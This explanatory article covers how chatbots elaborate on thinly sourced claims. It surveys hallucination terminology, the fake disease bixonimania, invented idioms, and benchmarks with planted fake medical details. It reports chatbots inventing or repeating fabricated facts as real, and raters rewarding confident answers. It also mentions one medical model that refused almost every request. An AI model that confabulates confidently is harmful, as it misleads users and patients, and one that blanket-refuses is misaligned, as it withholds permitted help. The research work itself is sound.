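# How language models invent explanations, figures and details for claims with little evidence behind them

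## What does it mean for a model to go beyond its source?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often give answers that contain more than the evidence behind them. Someone who asks about a disease mentioned on a single obscure web page may get back a cause, an estimate of how many people have it, a treatment and a journal reference, none of which are on the page. These additions can be true and useful, but they can also be invented, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone.

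A model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token it could write next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process, without looking up any facts. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, treats false output as a natural result of this design, because predicting tokens can produce inaccurate sentences as well as accurate ones.

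A source is text that a model receives and should rely on. The user may paste it into the prompt, or the software may run a search first and give the model the passages it finds, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Often there is no source, and the model has only the user's wording and what it learned in training. The model's expectations from training, called its prior, still affect its answers when it does have a source. A claim is thinly sourced when its only support is one or two weak documents or the way the user worded the question.

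### Faithful and true are different things

Faithfulness measures how far the source supports the statements in an answer, while factuality measures how far those statements are true. Support means entailment, so a supported statement must be true whenever the source is. Rewordings of the source count as supported, as does anything a careful reader could infer from it.

Suppose a tourist leaflet contains a single claim, that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. The claim is false. A user gives the leaflet to a model and asks for a short account of it. The answer might include the following four sentences.

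| Sentence in the answer | Relation to the leaflet | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The wall is visible from the Moon. | Repeats it | No |
| Much of the surviving wall dates from the Ming dynasty. | Adds to it | Yes |
| The wall is not visible from the Moon. | Contradicts it | Yes |
| The Apollo 11 crew photographed the wall from the lunar surface. | Adds to it | No |

The repetition is false but completely faithful, so it would get a perfect faithfulness score, which compares an answer only with its source. Nothing in the leaflet supports the remark about the Ming dynasty, so that remark is unfaithful even though it is true. Even a correction can be unfaithful. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of machine-written summaries, includes a passage with the claim that water has a smell, and a summary that calls water odorless counts as a hallucination. "Hallucination" is the usual word for all these cases,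 and researchers use it both for text that is false and for text that departs from its source.

Researchers also classify hallucinations by how the text departs from its source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts or garbles what the source contains. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a widely cited overview, gives examples from the translation of a Chinese sentence that means "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday." In one bad translation, Jerry does not go to the bookstore, which is an intrinsic hallucination. In another, Michael goes happily with his friend. His mood and the friend are extrinsic hallucinations because the source neither mentions them nor rules them out.

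The friend is also an elaboration, which is content that a model adds to a claim beyond what the source contains, whether true or false. Elaborations are extrinsic, which makes them harder to catch. As *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) points out, a checker can find an intrinsic hallucination by comparing the output with the input, but needs outside information to find an extrinsic one.

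People also add details that are missing from the text they summarize. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had three annotators mark every unsupported word in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles, written by four computer systems and by the BBC's own journalists. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination, mostly of the extrinsic kind. The figure for the journalists was 77%, because their summaries were the articles' opening lines, which often carry a detail that the rest leaves out. Over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, whereas the researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. The systems were tiny by present standards, so the percentages are no guide to current models, but the comparison with the journalists still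 shows that a high count of additions does not by itself mean bad writing.

"Extrinsic" has since acquired a second meaning, which matters when comparing hallucination rates across papers. In *HalluLens*, a set of tests from Meta, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Ji is the lead author of the 2022 survey, so this is partly a change of mind. They reason that factuality needs an outside authority on what is true, while hallucination can be judged against what the model had access to. On this view, if a model's training ended in September 2023 and it says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, it is out of date but not hallucinating. If it describes the stock of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, it is hallucinating extrinsically. If it is given a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and it answers "Paris",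 it is hallucinating intrinsically, even though Paris is correct.

The scheme is tidy but hard to apply, because hardly anyone outside a company can inspect its model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that every model has trained on Wikipedia and by asking about invented things that no training data could contain. Another problem is that their "intrinsic" class includes content that the supplied text merely fails to support, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) interprets the class the same way. The Apollo photograph in the leaflet example is therefore an extrinsic hallucination under the 2022 definition but an intrinsic one under the 2025 definition. The 2022 definition is more useful for additions to a given source because it separates them from contradictions.

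### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

"Hallucination" had a fairly positive meaning when it entered computing. Ji and colleagues recount that computer vision researchers used it for software that sharpens a blurred picture by filling in detail the camera never recorded. The word later came to mean an error.

Psychiatrists have a more basic objection to the word "hallucination", which means a sensory experience with no external stimulus, because a language model has no sensory experience. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) proposed borrowing the name of a different symptom, "confabulation". The word comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story, and its clinical use goes back to Korsakoff's descriptions of patients with amnesia. According to the short history in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Bonhoeffer distinguished a "confabulation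 of embarrassment" in 1901, which covers a gap in memory.

In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a patient whose frontal brain damage had impaired his memory. Henry correctly reported that he was married with four children. When asked how long he had been married, he said four months, though it had been 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he said, falsely, that they were adopted. He believed both answers, so he was not lying, and he gave the second because someone had asked a sensible question about the first.

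Such stories can be very hard to spot. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who told the radiologist before a brain scan that he had only come to the hospital to accompany a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed something wrong with MG too. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Healthy people do something similar when they explain their own choices. In an experiment that Bortolotti discusses, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to take the pair on the far right, then said they had chosen it for its qualities.

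*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026), which compares psychiatric symptoms with machine errors, makes the fullest recent case for the word "confabulation". It proposes keeping "hallucination" for speech-recognition software, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke, especially over silence or noise. It argues that chatbots confabulate, meaning that they fill gaps in their information with something plausible, and that leading questions make this more likely, as they do with people. The paper limits the comparison to observable behaviour, because chatbots have no personal memories to lose and, in its view, work by fundamentally different mechanisms. It also excludes a large group of errors, those that a model repeats from its training data, because in those cases the model is misinformed rather than filling a gap.

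Others define confabulation differently. NIST applies the word to nearly any confident falsehood, and to output that diverges from the prompt. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that initializes the software's random choice among likely tokens. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one, even when given identical instructions. For thinly sourced claims, it works best to use a definition between these two, in which confabulation is elaboration that fills a gap with invented content and presents it as fact. This includes the Apollo photograph but not repeating the leaflet's error about the Moon.

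Some writers think "confabulation" is too kind a word and prefer "bullshit". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Bullshit therefore "need not be false", according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) attributes this indifference to training. Companies train models towards the answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer a confident, complete answer to an admission of ignorance. The result is "bullshit without bullshitter", because it comes from the reward and not from any attitude towards the truth. DeVilling goes too far in concluding that truth carries no weight in this process, since the paper notes a few pages earlier that Anthropic includes truthfulness among its training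 principles.

*ChatGPT is not bullshit*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, argues that the label misreads both the philosophy and the technology, and stresses that Frankfurt's project was a moral one. The label also has a practical limitation. Frankfurt's term describes how text is produced, so it covers a model's true sentences as well as its false ones. It may be fair as a criticism of chatbots in general, but it doesn't help someone decide which of two sentences to cross out.

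All three words originally described people, and critics object to applying them to models. NIST notes the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software, though its own preferred term, "confabulation", comes from neurology. Smith and colleagues concede the risk but argue that a precise metaphor does less harm than an imprecise one. The critics are right that a name isn't evidence of how a model works. Henry believed what he said, but a model's output doesn't show that the model believes anything. Still, a definition that mentions only the answer, the source and the gap between them makes no claim about a mind, and "confabulation" at least points to that gap.

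### When an addition is legitimate

If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President but never states that he held it, a journalist who writes "President Obama" in a summary has, strictly speaking, gone beyond the source, though readers wouldn't object. Maynez and colleagues give this example and argue that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is true given both the document and that knowledge. They acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this. Tolerance for additions is low for summaries and higher for conversation. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts additions in open-ended dialogue if they introduce no false facts.

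Whether the addition is true matters first, but philosophers who study confabulation in people doubt that truth is enough. A patient with no access to his own biography may guess his age correctly, which Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, calls "veridical confabulation". Because a confabulated answer can be true, Bortolotti would define confabulation by missing evidence. Bernecker thinks that definition is also inadequate, and looks instead to whether the answer depends in the right way on what the person once experienced. The sotorasib question raises the same problem for models. When the model names the correct mutation, its answer is true but deserves little more trust than the wrong one it gives on the next try.

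A reader who sees only one answer cannot tell a lucky guess from knowledge, but the answer can mark where the source stops. From "The leaflet gives no date, but much of the surviving wall is from the Ming dynasty", the reader can see which part to check elsewhere. Without the first clause, the addition is still true, but the reader gets a wrong idea of what the leaflet contains. That hardly matters for a tourist, but it can matter a great deal for a doctor who reads a summary of a patient's record and needs to know what is in the record. A false addition is most worrying when it passes for part of the source. If the model marks the addition as its own, it is still an error, but the reader has some chance of catching it.

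A model can at least draw on real knowledge about the Great Wall, but any figure it gives for how many people have a made-up disease such as bixonimania must be invented.

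## What have chatbots said about things that do not exist?

Much of what chatbots wrote about bixonimania, a fake disease, was already in the hoax, though the story is a popular example of chatbots making things up. Perplexity, an AI search engine, answered that one in 90,000 people have the disease. A chatbot almost certainly didn't invent that figure, because it was in a fake research paper the day before Perplexity gave it.

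### How a made-up disease reached the chatbots

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania as a teaching example. It supposedly turns the eyelids pink and is caused by blue light from screens. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that few of her students knew how companies build language models or where the data comes from. She wanted a case they could follow from a loose mention on the web to a full-blown disease in a chatbot's answers.

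In mid-March 2024 her team put two posts about it on the blogging site Medium. By 13 April Microsoft's Copilot had called the disease "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini had written that it was "caused by excessive exposure to blue light". The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reported these answers in Nature in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarizes his article.

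The fake papers came later. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) went online on 26 April at Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed. *Bixonimania* (2024), the report of an imaginary randomized trial, followed on 6 May. Perplexity gave its prevalence figure on 27 April. Also in April, ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might mean they had bixonimania.

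Osmanovic Thunström had not expected this to work, because she thought a couple of blog posts were too few for a model to pick up and that some filter would keep the preprints out. Her explanation starts with Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that AI companies use as training data. But that route is slow, because a company has to collect the pages, train a model on them and release it. Only four weeks passed between the posts and the first answers, and only a day between the first paper and Perplexity's figure. Perplexity and Copilot can search the web while they answer, so they more likely found the pages that way. If so, the posts and papers were direct sources for the answers, and it makes sense to ask which parts of each answer came from them.

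### The planted clues

Anyone who read the papers with moderate attention would have noticed that something was wrong. The lead author is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that Osmanovic Thunström translates as "the Lying Loser". The April paper's acknowledgements include a professor at the Starfleet Academy and her lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and it lists funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". It also reports that its software detects bixonimania with 92% accuracy, which it calls impressive "as this entire paper is made up".

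The participants in the May paper are "fifty made-up individuals". The paper also reports a stronger effect in people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z. The real Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, has only six types, numbered I to VI. Both papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red light.

Copilot and Gemini gave their April answers before either paper was public, so they could not have been relying on, or ignoring, a text that mentions the Starfleet Academy.

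Perplexity could have found the April paper, but perhaps only part of it. The abstract has no disclaimer that anything is invented, and the only odd thing in it is the definition of blue light. The same is true of the May abstract, apart from the skin types. Search software often gives a model a short extract instead of the whole document, and an extract from either abstract would have mentioned the disease without the disclaimer.

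Presenting bixonimania as real would be harder to excuse in a model that had the full April paper. The paper's conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature", so an accurate account of the whole text would have to say that the disease is fictional. Leaving this out while repeating other statements from the paper would be a serious error, but a checker that looks only for added content would not find it, because it is an omission.

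### What was in the hoax and what was new

The table compares the reported answers from April 2024 with the two papers. The Medium posts are the weak point in this comparison because they were the only material about bixonimania online when chatbots gave the first answers, and they are no longer at their original addresses.

| Answer | In the fake papers? | Did the model add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot: the disease is relatively rare | Yes, but they came later | Unclear |
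| Gemini: blue light causes it | Yes, but they came later | Probably not |
| Gemini: see an ophthalmologist | No | Probably |
| Perplexity: one person in 90,000 has it | Yes, a day earlier | Almost certainly not |
| ChatGPT: a user's symptoms may fit it | The symptoms are there | It applied them to the user |

The prevalence figure is the easiest to trace. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* went online on 26 April 2024, according to the server's record, with an abstract that describes the disease as "affecting roughly 1 in 90,000 individuals". Perplexity gave the same figure the next day. No public log shows which pages Perplexity retrieved, so this could be a coincidence, but a model guessing the prevalence of a rare disease would be unlikely to produce 1 in 90,000. One of the hoaxers' Medium posts was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", so the figure may have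 been online since March.

The figure appears once in the paper, in the abstract, and nothing in the methods or results explains where it came from. A careful human reader might have doubted it, since a study that trains software on a collection of images can't normally show how common a disease is in the population. Perplexity repeated an unjustified number, which is a different error from inventing one.

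A resemblance between a chatbot's answer and a source is weak evidence by itself that the answer came from that source. Copilot called the disease "intriguing", and the May paper refers to "this intriguing condition", but Copilot's answer appeared three weeks before the paper, so the word can't have come from there. Anyone might use "intriguing" about an odd disease. Copilot's phrase "relatively rare" may have come from the Medium posts, or Copilot may have inferred that a disease with almost no web pages must be rare. There isn't enough surviving evidence to tell which.

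Gemini can't have guessed the link to blue light from the name, because nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests light. The link came either from the posts or from the person asking. According to Smithsonian magazine, some of the answers came from direct questions about bixonimania and others from questions about eyelid discoloration due to blue light. In the second kind, the user had already named blue light as the cause.

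Gemini may have made the claim sound more certain. It said without qualification that blue light was the cause, whereas the April paper describes only "a potential link" and calls the exact cause elusive. The May paper makes a stronger claim, ending its abstract by suggesting "a causative role". Neither paper was out when Gemini answered, so a fair comparison would need the wording of the posts.

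Gemini's advice to visit an ophthalmologist is the best candidate for a detail it added itself, since neither paper gives patients that advice. It is also the most sensible part of the answer, because a person with sore, discolored eyelids may well need treatment. Heilig also mentions the advice in *BIXONIMANIA & CO*, a guest post for the library of the Medical University of Vienna.

Osmanovic Thunström has described conversations in which ChatGPT suggested bixonimania to her when she gave only symptoms. The chatbot would start with conjunctivitis and allergies. Once she had ruled those out, it would ask about screen time, and she would mention that she was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. It would then go through other conditions, such as hyperpigmentation, before arriving at bixonimania. Much of this route is also in the April paper, which warns that doctors often confuse bixonimania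 with conjunctivitis when they don't consider blue-light exposure, though the model may also have reasoned its way to the diagnosis to some extent.

In the April paper, most of the imaginary patients lose their symptoms after two weeks of treatment with glasses that filter blue light. The paper also has a reading list, which includes a case study in the *Journal of Dermatological Rarities*. A chatbot that recommended the glasses or listed the case study would therefore be repeating the hoax, unlike a model that makes up its own references.

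This makes bixonimania a poor test of elaboration, at least from 26 April 2024 onwards. The evidence for the disease was worthless, but the hoaxers had written plenty of text about it, including its cause, prevalence and treatment. A model that had only the name would have to invent those details. The case is much better evidence that chatbots in 2024 could accept an obviously bad source.

### The dermatologists who cited it

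People accepted the source as well. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in Mullana, India. It appeared that November in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, against 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. In discussing this result, the paper describes bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, and cites the May preprint.

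Their sentence ends with an added claim that "further research on the mechanism is underway", but the preprint says only that further research "is warranted". Nobody has established whether they skimmed the preprint, copied the reference from somewhere else or had help from a chatbot. The fake disease was convenient for them because they had a real correlation with screen time and bixonimania offered a reason for it.

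Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made the models treat bixonimania as more real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned the disease by name. That is plausible, but she didn't test it by comparing answers from before and after. However, a chatbot that called bixonimania an emerging form of dark circles would now be accurately repeating a published medical paper.

Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, about a week before the Nature article came out. Preprints.org withdrew the trial report on 10 April, and the notice on *Bixonimania* gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason. By then it had been online for almost two years.

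### How far the case can be trusted

Nature reported that in early 2026 chatbots still sometimes treated bixonimania as a real condition and sometimes questioned whether it existed. The wording of the question affected the answer. Asking what bixonimania is falsely assumes that it exists, while asking whether it is real invites the model to check. A quoted answer therefore reveals little about how a chatbot usually behaved unless the question is included.

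Osmanovic Thunström's questioning was informal. She knew which diagnosis she was looking for, and in the conversations about symptoms she kept asking after the chatbot had offered several reasonable alternatives. Her conversations show that a chatbot could suggest bixonimania, but not how often it would have done so for an ordinary patient with itchy eyes. Measuring that would require fixing the questions in advance, asking each one many times and counting all the answers, as researchers at Mount Sinai in New York have done with made-up details in medical prompts.

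A comparison with a second invented disease that had no web pages would also help. If a chatbot gave a prevalence figure for that disease, it must have made the figure up. Without such a comparison, the recorded answers don't show which details a model found and which it would have produced anyway.

Journalists, like chatbots, can add a figure to a thinly sourced claim. Nobody knows how many people received the false diagnosis, but according to the full headline of *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on the site Nurse.org, ChatGPT diagnosed it "to thousands". Neither Osmanovic Thunström's interview nor Smithsonian magazine's summary contains such a number.

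It is too late to repeat the experiment with today's models because a search for bixonimania now leads to news reports about the hoax. Several chatbots began giving correct answers after the Nature article, but a model that calls the disease fake may be repeating those reports rather than judging sources better than Copilot did in 2024.

### Idioms with no source at all

In April 2025, people noticed that they could type a nonsense sentence followed by the word "meaning" into Google and get an explanation from AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries shown above its search results. The most famous example was "You can't lick a badger twice", which Google explained as a saying that you can't trick someone a second time after they have fallen for something. This didn't work with every phrase, but it worked often enough that people made a game of it.

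The user had made up the sentence moments earlier, so there was no hoax page to repeat, and everything in the answer beyond those words came from the model. The explanation is still a decent reading of the sentence, since to lick someone can mean to beat them, and a badger that has lost one fight might well be warier in the next. A person might come up with something similar if asked what the sentence could mean. The confabulation was to present it as a saying that people actually use.

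Some answers also supplied a history. WIRED reported that one answer described "never throw a poodle at a pig" as a proverb with a biblical origin. That origin was false, and unlike an interpretation, it was a claim about the past that readers couldn't judge from the phrase alone.

Google replied that when a search is nonsensical or rests on a false premise, its systems try to find the most relevant results from the limited web content available. That describes the difficulty fairly, but it doesn't explain why the system wrote an answer when there was nothing relevant to find. The word "meaning" probably contributed a lot to the error. Nearly everyone who types it after a phrase has met the phrase somewhere, so the word is good evidence that the phrase has a meaning.

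### One web page about hot dogs

In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship in South Dakota that doesn't exist. Within a day, Google's AI and ChatGPT were giving his ranking to people who asked about the subject, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

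Here the chatbots had one source and mostly repeated it. An answer that names Germain as the champion matches his page but is false, like the summary that repeats the tourist leaflet's error about the Great Wall. A model that added nothing to its sources would still have made this mistake. To avoid it, the model would have had to detect that the only support for the claim was a flattering page Germain had written about himself.

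Some of the answers mentioned that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a statement that it was not satire, and the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while. If that impression is right, the page's statement about its own reliability affected the answers, although the models had no independent way of checking it. The bixonimania papers included the opposite statement, that everything was made up, but claims about the disease still spread.

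## How often do models build on a made-up detail in controlled tests?

Measured rates range from under 10% to over 80%, depending on the model, the question and what the researchers count as a failure. In each test, researchers invent something, such as a disease, a blood test or a professor, and mention it in a question as though it were real. The model must have made up any specific facts it gives about the invented thing, whereas details about bixonimania could have come from another source.

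### Fake diseases in patient cases

The most widely reported test comes from Mount Sinai in New York. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 vignettes describing imaginary patients. Each contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Physicians checked the vignettes, which came in short and long versions with the same medical content. Six models responded to each vignette with ordinary settings, with a cautionary prompt, and with the temperature at zero, which makes a model always pick the most likely token. This produced 5,400 answers, 300 for each model under each condition.

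With ordinary settings, the models accepted the fake detail in 66% of answers on average. GPT-4o did best, at 53%. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that the worst model, a distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained on a larger one's output), accepted it in more than 80% of cases. The researchers' summary gives a range of 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. That range must leave out the cautionary prompt, because GPT-4o's rate with it was far below 50%.

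HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* (2025) quotes chatbot descriptions of made-up illnesses. One chatbot described Casper-Lew Syndrome as "a rare neurological condition" with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. Helkand Disease was described as "a rare genetic disorder characterized by intestinal malabsorption and ...". Both read like medical dictionary entries, and a doctor from another specialty might see nothing wrong with them.

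The 66% also includes answers that invented much less. According to Medical Economics, the team counted any answer that endorsed the fake detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A model would therefore have failed for recommending that the fictitious "serum neurostatin" test be repeated, even if it never explained what the test was. Ignoring the test would have counted as a pass, although the doctor who mentioned it would have received no warning. The figure is best read as an upper limit on how often the models made up more information about the detail.

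The one-line cautionary prompt told the model to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. With it, the average error rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, describes this as "cutting those errors nearly in half", but the average fell by only a third, and GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half. Every vignette contained a fake detail, so the results don't show whether the prompt also made the models doubt real tests and diseases.

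Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness in choosing each token, made no significant difference. When a case mentions Helkand Disease, the most likely continuation already seems to treat it as a real disease, so the inventions probably don't come from the model occasionally picking an unlikely token. The models failed slightly more often on the short vignettes than on the long ones.

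### False advice in discharge notes

The same group published a larger study in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, this time on false medical advice. Sources disagree about its size. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. A Lancet commentary on the study, which appears in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models. The larger figures are almost certainly right, since they match the detailed accounts of the results, and nobody has explained the smaller ones.

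The false advice came from three kinds of text. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each real discharge note, the summary a hospital writes when a patient leaves. Physicians also picked 140 social media posts containing health myths and validated a set of simulated cases. According to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary of the study on HealthManagement.org, the basic prompt included an instruction to identify incorrect or fabricated information. The study therefore measures how often models miss a falsehood when instructed to look for one, but not what they add.

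Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false advice in 46.1% of discharge notes but only 8.9% of Reddit posts. One altered note contained advice for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. Klang concludes in the Mount Sinai press release that a claim's style influences these models more than its accuracy does.

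Comparing the notes with the posts gives only weak support for Klang's view, because they contained different claims. The posts repeated widely circulated myths, including one about rectal garlic, and the models' training data probably included debunkings of many of them. The advice in the notes to drink cold milk is less familiar and sounds harmless. The simulated cases also count against Klang's view, because they were clinical texts too and the models accepted few of the falsehoods in them.

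Another part of the study supports Klang better. The researchers presented the same claims with ten kinds of bad argument attached, so that only the wording changed. Acceptance rose when they added that a senior clinician had confirmed the claim, or that ignoring it could have serious consequences. It fell by almost 20 percentage points, to about one in eight, when they added that many people supported the claim. Perhaps the models had learned to associate appeals to popularity with misinformation, though the experiment can't confirm this.

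GPT-4o did well again, accepting 10.6% of the false statements, while Gemma-3-4b, a small model from Google, accepted more than 60%. Models with under 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% on average, and most of those with over 30 billion accepted less than 25%. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. One of the medical models, MediPhi, accepted 0%, but only because it refused almost every request.

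### What the orthodontic audit counted

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models in May and June 2026, without web search. Twenty questions were about invented subjects. Another 25 were realistic clinical questions with a fabricated detail, such as a non-existent bracket system listed among real ones. The other 55 contained nothing false.

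Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained some unsupported content. Only 65 (13.0%) contained something that Allaf and Ozcan considered clinically consequential, meaning that a clinician who acted on it might treat a patient differently. Both figures depend heavily on the coding rules.

The 89.8% figure mainly reflects bad references. An answer qualified if the checking software failed to verify one or more of its citations, including cases where the request to the database failed. Seventy-eight answers qualified for that reason alone, and without them the rate is 74.2%. Llama 3.3 had unsupported content in every answer, which is unsurprising because it gave almost 11 citations per answer and about half of them could not be found. Claude Opus 4.5 gave three per answer, and the software found no record of 16% of them.

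A different rule covered the invented devices, protocols and discoveries. An answer to a question with a planted fake counted as a fabrication if it had at least 500 characters and none of 36 hedging phrases. Nearly all the answers were long enough, so the result usually depended on the phrases, which made the test crude. It could count a denial that the fake item existed as a fabrication if the wording wasn't on the list. It could also miss a page of inventions that followed the word "may". The second problem was small, because ignoring the hedges altogether raised the clinical rate only from 13.0% to 14.4%.

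An answer's severity rating depended on what kind of thing the researchers had invented. A fake treatment protocol counted as clinically consequential, a fake device as a waste of time and money, and a fake citation as an obstacle to checking. This largely explains why 70% of the answers about planted fakes in skull measurement and tooth movement were rated clinically consequential, compared with none of those about fake cases and landmark studies. If fake devices also counted as clinically consequential, the overall rate of such answers would be 24.8% instead of 13.0%. Allaf and Ozcan acknowledge the good argument for including them, which is that a clinician who chooses a non-existent device over a suitable one has made a clinical error.

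In the audit, 175 of the 225 answers (78%) to questions with a planted fake contained no hedging phrase. The share was 58% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 91% for Llama 3.3. This secondary result is the audit's most useful figure for comparison with the Mount Sinai vignettes. The method is rougher than Omar and colleagues', but the result is in the same range.

The audit also has a category for unsupported numbers, such as a force value or a prevalence figure with no source. The software flagged an answer if it had at least two such numbers and no verified citation, or at least three and under 30% of its citations verified. It flagged 53 answers, and both authors then rated each one without knowing which model had written it. They judged that 36 were acceptable but unsourced, nine contained a wrong value, and eight could not be settled. The high share of acceptable answers is reassuring only for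 subjects with real facts to remember, since no prevalence figure for Helkand Disease could be correct. The rule probably missed some cases too, because an answer with two invented numbers could avoid being flagged if it had one genuine citation, even if the cited paper contained neither number.

### Invented experts and invented terms

Other tests introduce the made-up detail later or remove the surrounding context. In *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, Baxi (2025) had GPT-5.1 interview nine models about eight textbook ideas, including natural selection and Newton's second law. Over the first three turns, the interviewer asked for an explanation, an example and a checkable detail. In the fourth, it cited a made-up expert, such as Professor Eleanor Vance of Cambridge, and asked the model to evaluate the expert's thesis. Three models, including GPT-5.1, then scored each answer for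 accuracy from 0 to 1.

In 18% of the 360 conversations, the answer about the invented authority scored below 0.5, meaning it had more errors than correct information. This rate is low compared with the medical results, but the scoring is lenient towards elaboration. An answer could discuss Vance's thesis respectfully, surround it with true statements about natural selection and still score well. Baxi also concedes that a model might go along with the premise to be cooperative, and that no human checked the judges.

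The test's overall index deserves much less weight. The correlation between accuracy on the fabricated authority and the index is −0.817, so models with more accurate answers at that point tended to have a lower index. Baxi reads this the opposite way, as proof that rejecting fabrications makes a model robust. The formula divides by a measure of accuracy, so being right lowers a model's index. The labels also don't follow Baxi's own rules. Baxi labels GPT-5 "brittle" with an index of 0.534, although the stated limit for that label is 0.30.

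In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested made-up terms and names on a far larger scale. They generated over 60,000 by recombining pieces of real ones, then discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books and papers. The remaining ones include the drug name Clutterine, the legal term "contempt bonis" and the Dock Hill miners' strike. A model passes if it abstains, for example by expressing doubt, asking for context or offering a guess based on the parts of the word. Any other answer counts as a hallucination.

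Failure rates varied widely among the six small open models that answered the full set, with Llama 3.1 8B failing on 7.3% of questions and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%. A low rate doesn't always show good judgement, since Llama 3.1 8B and the other most cautious models also abstained more often on common, real concepts. The wording of the question also mattered. On a smaller set of about 1,000 terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 2.8% of the time when asked whether a term existed and 35% when asked what it meant. But for names of events and works, it failed on 29% of both kinds of question.

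Some of these failures are debatable. One of the supposedly non-existent terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by the drug is interpreting it sensibly. The model makes an error if it adds a date of discovery. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that a term missing from their collection may still exist.

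Models sometimes invented details even when they abstained. The researchers read 64 answers that had passed and found false or non-existent information about related concepts in 11 of them. A model might correctly say that it knows of no such disease, then give false information about a similar one.

### Do newer models do better?

Some models have become much better at rejecting made-up details, but the improvement isn't general. The clearest evidence is BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions that Peter Gostev wrote using real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. According to Steel.dev, the second version dates from March 2026, and one of its 13 techniques is inventing a plausible framework. Other questions combine real things in ways that make no sense, so the test covers more than invented entities. Three models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial recognition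 or acceptance.

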